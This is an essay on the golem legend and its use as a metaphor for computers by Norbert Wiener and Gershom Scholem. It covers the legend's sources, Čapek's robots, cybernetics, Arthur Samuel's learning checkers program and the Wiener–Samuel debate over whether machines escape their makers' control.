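# The golem and the computer: Norbert Wiener's God and Golem, Inc. and Gershom Scholem's address on Golem Aleph

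## The golem legend and the two men who applied it to computers

In 1964 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on religion and the new science of self-regulating machines. In it he called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague, the clay servant of legend. On 17 June 1965 Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, gave the address dedicating a new computer named Golem Aleph, "Golem A", at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel. Scholem also compared the computer with the golem of Prague.

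In Jewish tradition, a golem is a figure of clay or earth brought to life by letters or a divine name. According to *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, a New Atlantis essay on the legend's use in bioethics, the Jewish golem has only a tiny part in Wiener's book beyond the title, while Scholem compared the golem and the computer far more systematically, though with a light touch. Golem tales span some fifteen centuries, and modern readers combine features from different ones.

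### Rava's man and the letter rituals

The word *golem* occurs once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139:16, where it means something like an embryo or unformed body. In the Talmud, the central compilation of rabbinic law and lore, it means anything unfinished. In an encyclopaedia article reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, Scholem noted that one Talmudic legend calls Adam a golem during the first twelve hours of his existence, when he had a body but no soul.

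The story behind the later legend does not contain the word "golem". Rava, a Babylonian rabbi of the fourth century, "created a man" and sent him to a colleague, Rabbi Zera. Zera spoke to the man, got no answer, guessed that a fellow rabbi had made him, and told him to return to his dust. That is nearly the whole story, which is twenty-three words long in Aramaic and gives no reason for making or unmaking the man. The Talmud places it beside a claim that the righteous could create a world if they wished and a report of two sages who produced a calf every Sabbath eve and ate it. In *The Golem in Berlin*, his introduction to a 2016 exhibition catalogue, Peter Schäfer reads the calf story as a joke at the expense of human fantasies of omnipotence. The New Atlantis essay points out that nobody in the passage openly condemns Rava. Both readings fit, since the text forbids nothing and the rabbis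 produce only a speechless man and a calf to eat.

Later golem-makers worked from *Sefer Yetzirah*, the "Book of Creation", a short and cryptic text whose date scholars still dispute. In it God makes the world from ten numbers and the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet. Moshe Idel, a historian of Kabbalah, explains in *Golems and God* that God hews the letters from a primordial air and creates by combining them. At the end of *Sefer Yetzirah*, Abraham repeats what God did. The ability to create therefore lies in a technique that a person can learn. Idel contrasts this with the ancient magician Simon Magus, who boasted of making a boy out of air by his own power.

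In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, circles of Jewish pietists, chiefly in the Rhineland, treated the book as a manual. They shaped a figure from soil that nobody had worked, then walked around it reciting combinations of the letters with the name of God, in an order set out in long tables. The figure then rose, and when they walked the other way, reciting the combinations backwards, it sank into the earth. These pietists were the first to use *golem* as the fixed word for such a creature. They gave it no work to do. As Scholem read it, the rite was an ecstatic experience that completed a course of study, and the golem's only purpose was to come to life.

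### Elijah of Chełm and the golem that grew

The golem became a servant in later popular tales. Scholem traced the earliest of these to German Jews in the fifteenth century, and in the seventeenth century the scholar Joseph Delmedigo wrote that everybody told them.

The most influential golem tale is about Elijah, a rabbi of Chełm in Poland who died in 1583. His descendant Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century rabbi, recorded the tale as his father had told it, and the historian Shnayer Leiman, in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?*, translates the passage. In it, Elijah saw that his golem kept growing and feared that it would destroy the universe. As he pulled the holy name from its forehead, the golem struck him and scarred his face, then fell back to dust.

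Jakob Grimm published a version with no named rabbi in a German journal in 1808. In it, "Polish Jews" make a clay man that cannot speak but understands orders, does the housework and is never allowed out alone. It has the word *emet*, "truth", on its forehead, and it grows every day until it is stronger than everyone in the household. Out of fear they rub out the first letter, leaving *met*, "dead", and the figure collapses.

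### Rabbi Loew and the forgotten Sabbath

Wiener and Scholem both referred to the golem of Prague. Judah Loew ben Bezalel, also known as the Maharal, was a rabbi there in the reign of Emperor Rudolf II and died in 1609. The University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits* gives the folklorist Gantt Gurley's telling of the usual story. The rabbi makes a man of clay to cut wood, carry water and sweep, and animates it with a slip of paper that bears the name of God. He takes the paper out for the Sabbath, and the golem turns back into a lump. One week he forgets, and the golem goes into a frenzy. The rabbi tricks it and removes the paper, the clay collapses, and he promises never to do such a thing again.

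Nothing connects this story with Loew's lifetime. In *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, Leiman examined the proofs believers offer and found no trace of the golem in Loew's many writings, on his epitaph, or in the first full biography of him, published in 1745. These omissions alone prove little, but two writers of the 1780s also left out Loew's golem when they had good reason to mention it. Yedidiah Tiah Weil, who was born in Prague and lived there for many years, listed famous golems in a 1780 sermon, including one by Avigdor Kara, a Prague rabbi who died in 1439, and one by Elijah of Chełm. Saul Berlin, writing in 1784, knew a legend in which Loew used a divine name to bring the Prague castle down from heaven for a party, but his example of a golem involved a different rabbi, Naftoli.

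Scholem guessed that storytellers moved the golem from Elijah to Loew in the second half of the eighteenth century. Weil and Berlin make the earlier part of that period doubtful. Leiman also suggests that the story could have come from Kara, a local man whom Prague had half forgotten by the end of the century, just when Loew's books were being reprinted. No document shows the story passing to Loew from either man.

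The earliest known printed link between the Maharal and the golem has moved back several times. Historians first dated it to 1841, then found the story in Berthold Auerbach's novel *Spinoza* (1837). On the Main Line's *An earlier written source for the Golem of the Maharal from 1836* (2009), a post on a blog about old Jewish books, recounts this history and adds the 1836 source. Leiman accordingly dates the evidence to 1836, with a hint of something from 1835. On the Main Line's *The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* (2011) identifies a source from 1834, a footnote on Prague's Altneuschul, the Old New Synagogue, in *Der jüdische Gil Blas*, a comic novel that Joseph Seligmann Kohn published anonymously.

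Kohn's golem is milder than the familiar one. It has a paper with one name of God for weekdays and another for the Sabbath. One Friday night Loew forgets to change the paper, and when the congregation sings the 92nd Psalm, which brings in the Sabbath, the golem rages until the building sways. He halts the prayer and changes the paper, and the golem calms down without being turned back into clay. Kohn adds that Prague still marked the event with a pause in the Friday prayers, so the tale explained a local custom.

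One reader of the blog objected that the footnote might come from a later edition, since a review of September 1834 retells another of Kohn's legends about Loew but leaves out the golem. The blogger replied that the title page says 1834 and that a reviewer may well skip a line in a footnote. The blogger's argument seems better, and specialists agree: Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, trace three of the best-known Loew legends, including the golem, to Kohn's novel. Since Kohn presents the story as something Prague people told, it must be somewhat older than his book, but nobody knows how much older.

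Leopold Weisel's 1847 version of the legend was the standard one for about sixty years. In 1909 the Polish rabbi Yudl Rosenberg published a book in which Loew makes the golem to defend the Jews against the charge of ritual murder, and passed it off as the work of Loew's son-in-law. Gurley dates the golem's change from warning to protector to the early twentieth century, which is slightly late, because the golem already guards the ghetto in an 1890 story by I. L. Peretz, summarised in Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem*.

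### Obedience, muteness, growth and unmaking

The golem is an obedient servant only in the later tales. Rava's man does nothing except walk to Zera, and the Rhineland golem has no tasks. Schäfer describes the later golem as having no will of its own and obeying only its maker. But in the older versions, obedience does not cause the harm. Elijah's golem is dangerous because of its size, and Loew's because the rabbi neglects a routine.

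In Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", an enchanted broom does exactly what it is told and cannot be stopped, so it keeps fetching water until the house floods. Schäfer calls the ballad a direct descendant of a golem tale in which the rabbi's wife puts the golem to housework. The dates make this unlikely, because Goethe wrote the ballad in 1797, decades before anyone printed a story about Loew's golem, and the plot goes back to the Greek satirist Lucian. The New Atlantis essay lists the ballad among the fables Wiener used, along with "The Monkey's Paw" and the *Arabian Nights*, so although his golem takes its name from the Prague legend, its behaviour comes largely from other stories.

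The golem's muteness comes from the Talmud. Later writers said it cannot speak because it lacks an intellectual soul, and the sixteenth-century kabbalist Moses Cordovero held that a human being can give it vitality but nothing higher. Emden and his father discussed whether a golem could count towards the ten men required for communal prayer, and ruled that it could not.

In an older text, which Idel dates to between the eighth and eleventh centuries, the golem speaks well. The prophet Jeremiah and Ben Sira study *Sefer Yetzirah* together for three years, and a man appears with the words "the Lord God is truth" on his forehead and a knife in his hand. He scrapes off the first letter of *emet* ("truth"), so that the inscription reads "the Lord God is dead". When they ask why, he tells them about a builder whom the people made king, then deserted for others who had learned his craft. He means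 that if human beings can do what God did, people will abandon God for the makers. He then tells the two how to undo him. Jeremiah and Ben Sira never meant to compete with God, and Idel reads the story as a warning about how the public will take their success.

The motif of the growing golem comes from the Chełm legend. Kohn's footnote doesn't include it, but some later versions of the Prague story borrow it, and in them the huge golem buries its maker as it falls to pieces. Scholem used the motif in his 1965 comparison of the golem and the computer.

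In almost every tale the golem is unmade, by a method that matches how it was made. Zera speaks a command, the pietists reverse their letters, Grimm's householders erase a letter, and Loew removes his paper. The paper has precedents in Italian legends, current from the tenth century, in which a written name of God revives dead people, who die again when someone takes it away. The New Atlantis essay contrasts the golem story with *Frankenstein*. Modern readers tend to see in Mary Shelley's novel a lesson about science out of control, but they take the golem story to mean that a dangerous technology can still be mastered, because somebody does stop the golem in the end. The scar Elijah got from his golem is a reason to treat that lesson with caution.

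### Norbert Wiener and cybernetics

Wiener (1894–1964) was a child prodigy who took his Harvard doctorate at eighteen and taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. His father, a professor of Slavic languages, had emigrated from Białystok, and Wiener learned only in his teens that the family was Jewish. During the Second World War he and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns, which had to predict where a dodging pilot would be by the time the shell arrived. The problem led him to describe pilot, gunner and machine in the same terms. His 1948 book *Cybernetics* named the study of control and communication in machines and living beings after the Greek word for a steersman. By then he had publicly refused to help with weapons research. He died in March 1964, the year *God and Golem, Inc.* came out.

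The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, which means correcting an action by comparing its results so far with its goal. A simple example is a thermostat, which measures the room, compares the reading with the temperature someone has set, and turns the furnace on or off. The furnace changes the temperature, which supplies the next reading. The device needs no information about why the room is cold. If the correction comes too late or is too strong, the system overshoots, corrects too far the other way, and swings back and forth. Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth saw the same fault in patients with an injured cerebellum, whose hands swing wildly when they reach for a glass. A machine with feedback works toward its goal whether or not the person who set the goal chose well.

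### Gershom Scholem

Scholem (1897–1982) founded the academic study of Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition. He grew up in an assimilated family in Berlin, studied mathematics before he turned to Hebrew manuscripts, and wrote his doctoral dissertation on the *Bahir*, one of the earliest kabbalistic books. In 1923 he emigrated to Jerusalem, where he worked as a librarian and then taught at the new Hebrew University. Many nineteenth-century Jewish historians had dismissed Kabbalah as superstition. Scholem catalogued, dated and interpreted its texts, and his *Major Trends in Jewish Mysticism* (1941) gave the field its outline. By 1965, when he dedicated the Weizmann Institute's computer, he was the leading authority on the golem and had written a scholarly essay on it that specialists still use. Schäfer quotes a comic verse in which Scholem played on the similarity between "golem" and his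 own name.

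## Golem and machine before 1964: Čapek's robots and Wiener's Cybernetics

Writers had compared the golem to modern artificial beings before Wiener did so in 1964 and Scholem in 1965. The Czech writer Karel Čapek had called the robot a kind of golem by 1935, and Wiener himself had included the golem in a list of automata in 1948. These comparisons were brief, and most did not involve computers.

### Čapek's robots

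Čapek published his play *R.U.R.* in 1920, and the National Theatre in Prague staged it the following year. The initials stand for "Rossum's Universal Robots", a company that makes artificial people and sells them as workers and soldiers. The robots revolt and kill all the factory's staff except Alquist, who they hope can recover the formula for making more robots, which the humans destroyed during the revolt. He fails, but at the end two robots each offer to die in the other's place, and Alquist recognises them as a new Adam and Eve.

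Fifteen years later, in a 1935 interview, Čapek called the robot a "Golem in modern form", according to the Czech Center's *Robots and Golems Oh My*, a student exhibit on Prague's two artificial creatures. The exhibit quotes only those words, in English, without naming the newspaper or quoting the rest of the sentence, and takes them as confirmation that the legend influenced him when he wrote the play. They don't quite show that, since he could have noticed the resemblance after he finished. Gustav Meyrink's novel *The Golem*, which according to the Jewish Museum Berlin made the figure popular with a broad non-Jewish public, had appeared during the First World War, and a Prague writer of 1935 could hardly have missed the likeness.

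Better evidence of influence comes from the play itself. Murasov (2006), in *Die Entstehung des neuen Menschen aus dem Geiste der Automation* ("The origin of the new man from the spirit of automation"), lists the parallels. The factory's director explains in the prologue that the early robots were shapeless "work giants". Their raw material is a colloidal jelly, which Murasov treats as an echo of clay. Like the golem, the robots have life but no soul or sex, and they exist because an eccentric scholar worked out a secret. Murasov also argues that when a robot called Radius smashes statues and pictures in a library, he is rebelling against writing, the technique that gives a golem its life. This seems strained, because Radius breaks images, which Murasov connects with writing only because people look at both.

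The play also departs from the legend. In almost every golem tale somebody unmakes the creature, but in *R.U.R.*, as Murasov notes, the creatures win. A rabbi makes one golem and keeps it at home, while the company sells robots all over the world, so no one person can stop them all by rubbing out a letter or pulling out a slip of paper.

The robots weren't machines, either. The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* quotes what Čapek told the London *Saturday Review* after the premiere. Old Rossum, the inventor, wants to make an artificial man "in the chemical and biological, not mechanical sense" to prove God unnecessary. Young Rossum has no interest in God and just wants to manufacture. Čapek described the result as a product of the human brain that had escaped from human hands. In a newspaper column of June 1935, he complained that the public had replaced his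 robots with metal dummies full of cogwheels, when he had been thinking of modern chemistry and had meant the play as a protest against faith in machines. So his modern golem was an artificial living body. But by 1935 most people pictured robots as metal, and they could easily take his remark as a comparison between the golem and a machine.

### The golem in wartime and the atomic age

Maya Barzilai's book *Golem: Modern Wars and Their Monsters* follows the golem through the twentieth century. *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020) quotes her description of the golem of the First World War as "a wartime celebrity". Barzilai writes that after 1945 people still linked the golem with mass destruction, now including nuclear weapons, and also with cybernetic systems, by which she means both computers and cyborgs.

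The wartime golems had little to do with computing. Paul Wegener played the golem in three silent films between 1915 and 1920, and his clay giant fixed how audiences imagined it. In 1938 the journalist Egon Erwin Kisch, whom the Nazis persecuted as a Jew, claimed descent from Rabbi Loew and said that Prague could use a golem against the Nazis. He had in mind the newer versions of the legend, in which the golem protects the ghetto.

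In a letter of 1954, Wolfgang Pauli, one of the physicists who built quantum theory, compared modern physics to a golem. Physics had produced "soulless technology" and the atomic bomb, he wrote, and had become "a sort of golem", an "autonomous phenomenon" detached from the physicist's soul, although that soul brings physics into being. The Jewish Museum Berlin, which quotes the letter, presents it as a comparison between the golem and the bomb, but Pauli meant physics as a whole. He doesn't mention computers. By then Wiener had already used the golem himself.

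### The golem in Wiener's *Cybernetics*

The passage comes from the 1948 book's first chapter, which is about time. In Newton's physics, time is reversible and nothing new happens. The French philosopher Henri Bergson had contrasted this with the time of living things, which runs one way and always brings something new. Wiener wanted to show that modern automatic machines exist in Bergson's kind of time, as organisms do, and he argued this through a short history of engineering.

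In *Cybernetics*, Wiener writes that "the thought of every age is reflected in its technique," and he gives each age a leading craft. The seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries had lens grinders and clockmakers, whose watches copied the regular motion of the heavens. The later eighteenth and the nineteenth had the steam engine, and engineers studied how to turn heat into work. His own age was one of "communication and control". He distinguishes power engineers from communication engineers by their aims, not by the size of the current. Power engineers try to waste as little energy as possible, while communication engineers try to reproduce a signal accurately, whether it is the tap of a telegraph key or the turn of a ship's wheel that the rudder must follow.

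He then applies the scheme to artificial beings. People have always wanted to make working copies of living things, he argues, using the techniques of their own time. Scientists and philosophers also tend to explain real living things in terms of those techniques.

| Age | Artificial being | Matching account of living things |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | The golem of Prague | None that Wiener considers important |
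| Clockwork | Music box with little figures that turn on top | Descartes's animals as automata; Leibniz's monads, which keep time together like clocks |
| Steam | A "glorified heat engine" that burns fuel in place of the glycogen in muscles | The body as a heat engine that burns sugar, fat and protein |
| Communication and control | Photocell door opener, radar-guided gun, computing machine | The body as a system that receives, stores and sends messages |

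Leibniz thought the world consisted of soul-like units called monads, which never affect one another and agree only because God set them going together. Wiener compares them with the dancing figures on a music box. Nineteenth-century physiologists instead tracked the energy entering and leaving the body. Wiener thought this missed the point, because a nerve cell, like a vacuum tube, runs on a small supply of outside power, and we need to know which messages it passes on. Modern automata, like bodies, have sense organs, a memory, and parts that act on the world, and some can change their own rules based on past data. One theory can therefore cover both the machine and the body.

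The golem plays no part in that conclusion. Wiener says that neither the Greek nor the magical automaton lies on the main line to the modern machine, and that neither seems to have had much influence on serious philosophy. In 1948 he mentioned the golem as the first item in a list of automata and left the subject within a page.

The golem also fits Wiener's list badly. The music box, the engine and the door opener are real devices, but no working golem ever existed. The dates are awkward too. Loew died in 1609, just as Wiener's age of clocks begins, and the earliest known printed story of his golem dates from 1834, well into the age of steam. The Rhineland pietists, with their tables of letters, would have been a much better example of a magical technique. Their golem, and the later ones with a word on the forehead or a paper in the mouth, might even have belonged at the modern end of the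 list, because a written text sets them going. Vudka remarks that the letters nearly anticipate computer code. Wiener didn't make this connection in 1948, although messages were the subject of his book.

Wiener describes the golem in a single phrase, calling it a "bizarre and sinister concept" that the rabbi animated by "the blasphemy of the Ineffable Name", the name of God that Jews traditionally do not pronounce. He doesn't explain the charge of blasphemy, but the wording suggests that the rabbi offends both by using the holiest of names as a tool and by breathing life into clay, as God does with Adam in Genesis. Wiener finds the idea itself sinister, and he doesn't mention a rampage, a forgotten Sabbath or a servant that gets out of hand.

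The older Jewish sources judge Rava and the pietists less severely. The Ben Sira story, in which the danger is that people will abandon God for the golem's makers, comes closest to Wiener's view. Wiener's rabbi has more in common with Čapek's old Rossum, who sets out to make God superfluous.

Wiener passes no moral judgement on the other items on the list, even the device that aims guns at aircraft. He certainly had fears about the new machines, but he kept them separate from the golem. Elsewhere in *Cybernetics* he considers the hope that a better understanding of society might outweigh what the new science was adding to the concentration of power, and he calls it "a very slight hope". *What is an internet?* (Nemenyi, 2019), a philosophy thesis, develops the idea that every age has its machine into an account of the internet and of control.

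### The other tales in *The Human Use of Human Beings*

Wiener's next book on the subject, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), centred on these fears and explained the ideas of *Cybernetics* to general readers without the mathematics. Steve Heims, who introduced a later reprint, finds the first edition blunter and more political than the 1954 revision, which he finds more philosophical.

In the revised edition, Wiener warns his readers through fables, but the golem isn't among them. The index lists Adam, Faust, Mephistopheles and Santa Claus, but not the golem. The golem is also absent from the discussion of automata, where Wiener again uses the music box as the example of a machine that cannot respond to anything outside itself.

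The warnings grow out of a discussion of chess. Wiener had proposed a program that would examine every possibility two moves ahead and choose the most favourable position. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, improved on the plan and suggested that such a machine could be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations. Wiener took this seriously and added that the designer of a learning machine can build in a "preference", which makes some behaviour more likely but leaves other behaviour possible, or a "constraint", which nothing the machine learns can change. If the rules of chess are only a preference, a learning machine may turn without notice into one that does something else entirely.

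In a review of *Cybernetics*, the French Dominican Père Dubarle imagined that a machine might one day govern whole states. Wiener replied that the machines of his day were far too crude to take control of humanity by themselves. He feared that some people would use them to control the rest, or that politicians would adopt methods as narrow as a machine's without using one.

Wiener then uses two tales to describe two types of decision-making machine. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", as Wiener tells it, a father wishes for a hundred pounds and gets it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. A machine that cannot learn is like the paw, because it does exactly what people ask for, even if they meant something else. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a bottle and lets out an angry djinnee. A machine that can learn is like the djinnee, because it need not decide as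 its owners would have or in a way they could accept. In both cases the user remains responsible. Wiener writes that a person with a proper sense of tragedy will not hand the choice between good and evil to "the machine made in his own image".

That phrase comes close to describing the golem, so the golem's absence is striking. One likely reason is that the Prague story fits neither type. Loew's golem runs wild after a routine is forgotten, but it doesn't twist a wish or learn anything. The other stories work better as lessons about what to ask of a machine.

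### What was new in 1964 and 1965

In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener presents the book as a successor to *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He writes that some fifteen years had passed and that the unemployment automation might cause was no longer conjecture. Most of the material, including the monkey's paw, the djinnee, and the golem as an early attempt to imitate life, was already in his earlier books. Čapek, whom Wiener mentions in the new book, had linked the golem and the robot decades before.

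In 1964 Wiener brought the golem and the warnings together. He had written about the golem in 1948 without drawing a lesson from it, and when he drew the lesson in 1954 he did not mention the golem. Now he put it in his title and called the machine its modern counterpart. This was a weaker claim than calling the golem the machine's ancestor, so he did not have to withdraw his view that magic lay off the main line of engineering. Still, the golem now stood for machines in general, a far larger role than it had in *Cybernetics*.

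Scholem spoke a year after Wiener's book appeared, so he was not the first to compare the golem with machines. But Čapek had discussed fictional workers, Pauli physics, and Wiener machines in general, and none of them was an authority on the legend. Scholem, who had studied its sources for decades, compared the golem feature by feature with a particular computer named after it.

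## Wiener on learning machines: Samuel's checkers program

*God and Golem, Inc.* grew out of lectures Wiener gave at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar that summer at Royaumont, near Paris, where he developed the same ideas. In the preface, dated 30 August 1963, he wrote that he had completely rewritten and reorganised the material. The M.I.T. Press published the book in 1964. Michael Crichton, who later wrote *Jurassic Park*, reviewed it for Harvard's student newspaper in *Norbert Wiener On Man and His Machine*. He called it Wiener's first posthumous publication and compared reading it to watching a mountain goat bound from peak to peak.

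*God and Golem, Inc.* is subtitled *A Comment on Certain Points where Cybernetics Impinges on Religion*. The three points Wiener names are machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the coordination of machine and man. Learning matters to religion, he argues, because it's hard to see how a being that cannot learn could have a religion. Reproduction matters because in Genesis God makes man in his own image. The coordination of machine and man raises questions of ethics, and Wiener ties it to old legends about magic. Crichton thought Wiener put his practical worries about machines ahead of religion throughout.

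Wiener first takes up the scoffers' question of whether God can make a stone too heavy for him to lift. Either answer seems to limit God's power. Wiener compares this to the trouble people get into when they treat infinity as an ordinary number, and he concludes that words like "omnipotent" express reverence for very great power and are too loose to reason from. He therefore proposes to take small, well-understood cases from cybernetics and see what they reveal about religious stories. He admits that he will have to force the stories into his frame, as an anatomist can only explore by cutting. One reviewer of the 1965 British edition found Wiener's God only distantly connected with the God of Christian theologians, but largely blamed the theologians for not speaking a language that other disciplines could follow.

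### What counts as learning

For Wiener, a machine turns incoming messages into outgoing ones. It learns if it changes how it does this so as to do better by some standard of performance. A simple thermostat doesn't learn, because it never changes its rule for correcting the room's temperature.

Games suit this definition because it is clear who has won. Wiener contrasts them with the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are live hedgehogs and the Queen keeps changing the rules. Nobody could learn to win that game because nothing in it counts as success.

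Ticktacktoe is too simple to be interesting because a player who follows the known best policy never loses. The mathematician John von Neumann had argued that in theory any such game has a best policy, which players could find by following every line of play to its end. Wiener remarks that God would find chess and checkers (draughts) as trivial as people find ticktacktoe. But Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, estimated that a complete exploration of checkers would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of moves, which would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three billion choices a second.

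### How Samuel's program chose a move

Most of what Wiener says about learning machines rests on Samuel's work. Samuel wrote his first checkers program in 1952, in his spare time, and by 1955 he had a version that learned. He demonstrated it on television on 24 February 1956. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the president of IBM correctly predicted that showing the program to shareholders would raise the company's stock by fifteen points.

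*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) explains how Samuel's program scored each board position. The program measured several features, such as the difference in the number of pieces and each side's freedom to move, multiplied each measurement by a weight for the feature's importance, and added the results.

Wiener calls the same idea a "figure of merit", the number by which a game-playing machine ranks its possible moves. He gives two sets of weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces: 10:3:2 and 9:4:4. He doesn't work through a game with them, but two imaginary moves can show the effect of changing the weights.

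| Move | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Figure of merit at 10:3:2 | Figure of merit at 9:4:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 + 0 + 0 = **20** | 18 + 0 + 0 = **18** |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 + 6 + 2 = **18** | 9 + 8 + 4 = **21** |

The machine plays A with the original weights and B with the new ones, although the board and the rules are the same. An opponent who had worked out how the machine played would now predict the wrong move.

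Samuel's program also looked ahead. It generated every legal move, every reply, and so on, usually to a depth of at least three moves. If a capture was pending it went further, up to twenty, because a score means little halfway through an exchange. It then scored the positions at the ends of these lines and worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine. Suppose that one move leads to a position worth +20 or −7, depending on the reply, and another leads to +4 or +3. The program chooses the second, because that move leads to at least +3, while reaching +20 would require the opponent's cooperation. Samuel usually allowed about thirty seconds a move.

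Wiener leaves this search out. In his account the machine gives each legal move a figure of merit and plays the move with the highest figure, and he says that such machines don't work in von Neumann's way. Samuel's program did follow von Neumann's theory, except that it looked only a few moves ahead and used an estimate where the theory requires the final result of the game.

### How the program changed its weights

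Samuel tried two methods of learning, the simpler of which was rote. The program saved positions from its games on tape, along with the scores it had worked out for them by looking ahead. If it later met a saved position at the end of a three-move search, the saved score already reflected three more moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. To save space, it discarded positions it seldom used. With some 53,000 positions on tape, it played a very good opening and recognised most won and lost endings. Its middle game hardly improved because there were too many positions to store. Samuel rated the program a "rather better-than-average novice."

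Wiener describes the other method, which Samuel called generalization. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, replacing unhelpful ones from the reserve. After each of its turns, it compared the score it had given the board one turn earlier with the score it now obtained by looking ahead from the current board. If the earlier score was +4 and the new one +10, it had underrated its position, so the features that had counted in its favour needed more weight and those that had counted against it needed less. Samuel found changing the weights directly too crude, so the program kept a running record of how often each feature had pointed in the right direction and set the weights from that.

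This procedure needs no teacher, since a score that includes several moves of look-ahead is usually better than one that doesn't, and the program can use the better score to correct the other. But one weight has to stay fixed. Otherwise the program could settle on a feature that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, because the two scores would then always agree. Samuel therefore fixed the weight for being ahead in pieces. If he had reversed its sign, he noted, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers. Wiener's example differs from the real program in letting the weight for pieces change with the others.

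Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta, to test whether the changes were improvements. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three marks the program made a drastic change by cutting Alpha's leading weight to zero. Samuel compared learning to climbing towards the highest point in a landscape with many lesser peaks. Every small step from a lesser peak leads down, so the program needs a drastic change to move on.

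The first test had 28 games. Alpha won three of the first seven, playing extremely badly, then won six of the next seven. Good amateurs who played it around the twentieth game found it "tricky but beatable." By the end people described it as a better-than-average player, although it lost five of its last seven games to Beta. The learning was erratic, with at least twenty different features holding the largest weight at some point, partly because the program learned the wrong things from its opponents' blunders. Samuel then made the program change its weights more cautiously, and in a second series of 28 games Alpha won eighteen, lost four and drew six. The two series aren't strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights during some of the tests.

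Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote the program. He warned that he had not run enough games to prove the procedure was stable. After 28 games the generalizing program still couldn't win with two kings against one king in a double corner.

Wiener concludes from this that the program "did learn to win," and by a method no different in principle from a person's. He concedes that the machine almost certainly has fewer policies to choose from, but answers that human players' intelligence and imagination limit their choices too. He understates one difference, which is that a person learning checkers can notice something nobody has listed, while the program could choose and weight features only from Samuel's list. Samuel wanted it to invent its own features but had found no satisfactory way to make it do so.

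### A game between a maker and his creature

Wiener's religious argument begins with the Book of Job and Milton's *Paradise Lost*. He writes that the Devil plays a game with God in both, for Job's soul in the first and the souls of mankind in the second. In orthodox Jewish and Christian belief, the Devil is one of God's creatures, since otherwise the universe would have two rival powers. The game is therefore between a maker and something he has made.

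Wiener finds this game between God and the Devil absurd if God is all-powerful and all-knowing, because only a fool would play it and the Devil is supposedly a master of subtlety. He adds that an omnipotence that has to defend itself with thunderbolts is only very great strength, in which case the war in heaven might have ended with Satan on the throne. If God's power and knowledge are limited, the conflict is real and God could lose it. But everything the Devil can do seems to come from God, which raises the question of whether any maker, even a limited one, can play a serious game with his own creature.

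Samuel's program shows that a creature can owe all its abilities to its maker and still defeat him, if the maker is limited. Samuel built the program, supplied every feature it considered, and wrote the rules for how it changed, yet for a time it beat him rather consistently.

The argument only removes one reason for thinking that the contests in Job and Milton must be a sham. It gives no reason to think that God is limited. It also requires a limit on God's knowledge. Samuel lost because he couldn't foresee his program's moves, although he could have switched it off at any time. A God who was less than omnipotent but knew everything in advance would never be surprised by the Devil. Wiener does set aside omniscience along with omnipotence.

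The golem doesn't appear in this argument, although one of the tales would fit. Elijah of Chełm also lost a fight with his own creature, at least in that it scarred his face, but his golem was dangerous because it grew. The golems of legend don't improve with practice, a difference Scholem noted in 1965 when he compared them with the computer.

### The exchange in *Science*

Wiener and Samuel had already argued in public about what the program proved. Wiener lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and the association's journal, *Science*, published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People took this belief to mean that a machine must always remain under its maker's control,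 so they dismissed the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's warning that machines might come to rule mankind.

Wiener argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers," and that this could make them dangerous. He accepted that people can probably understand the parts of any machine eventually, but thought they may not do so in time because machines work much faster than people. He gave the example of a driver whose car may hit a wall before he can react to what he sees. As evidence, he offered the checkers program, which could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. People who had played it reported originality in its tactics and even in its weighting of strategy. Such machines, he wrote, escape from the "completely effective control" of the people who make them.

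Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic." He says it has no will and, apart from the odd malfunction, puts out only what was put in. The intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He argues that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

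He kept to this view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man." Two years later, he told the journalist Gilbert Burck that the machine beat him through infallible memory, accuracy and speed, not through any technique beyond human reach (Burck 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?*). It did in seconds a detailed, unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

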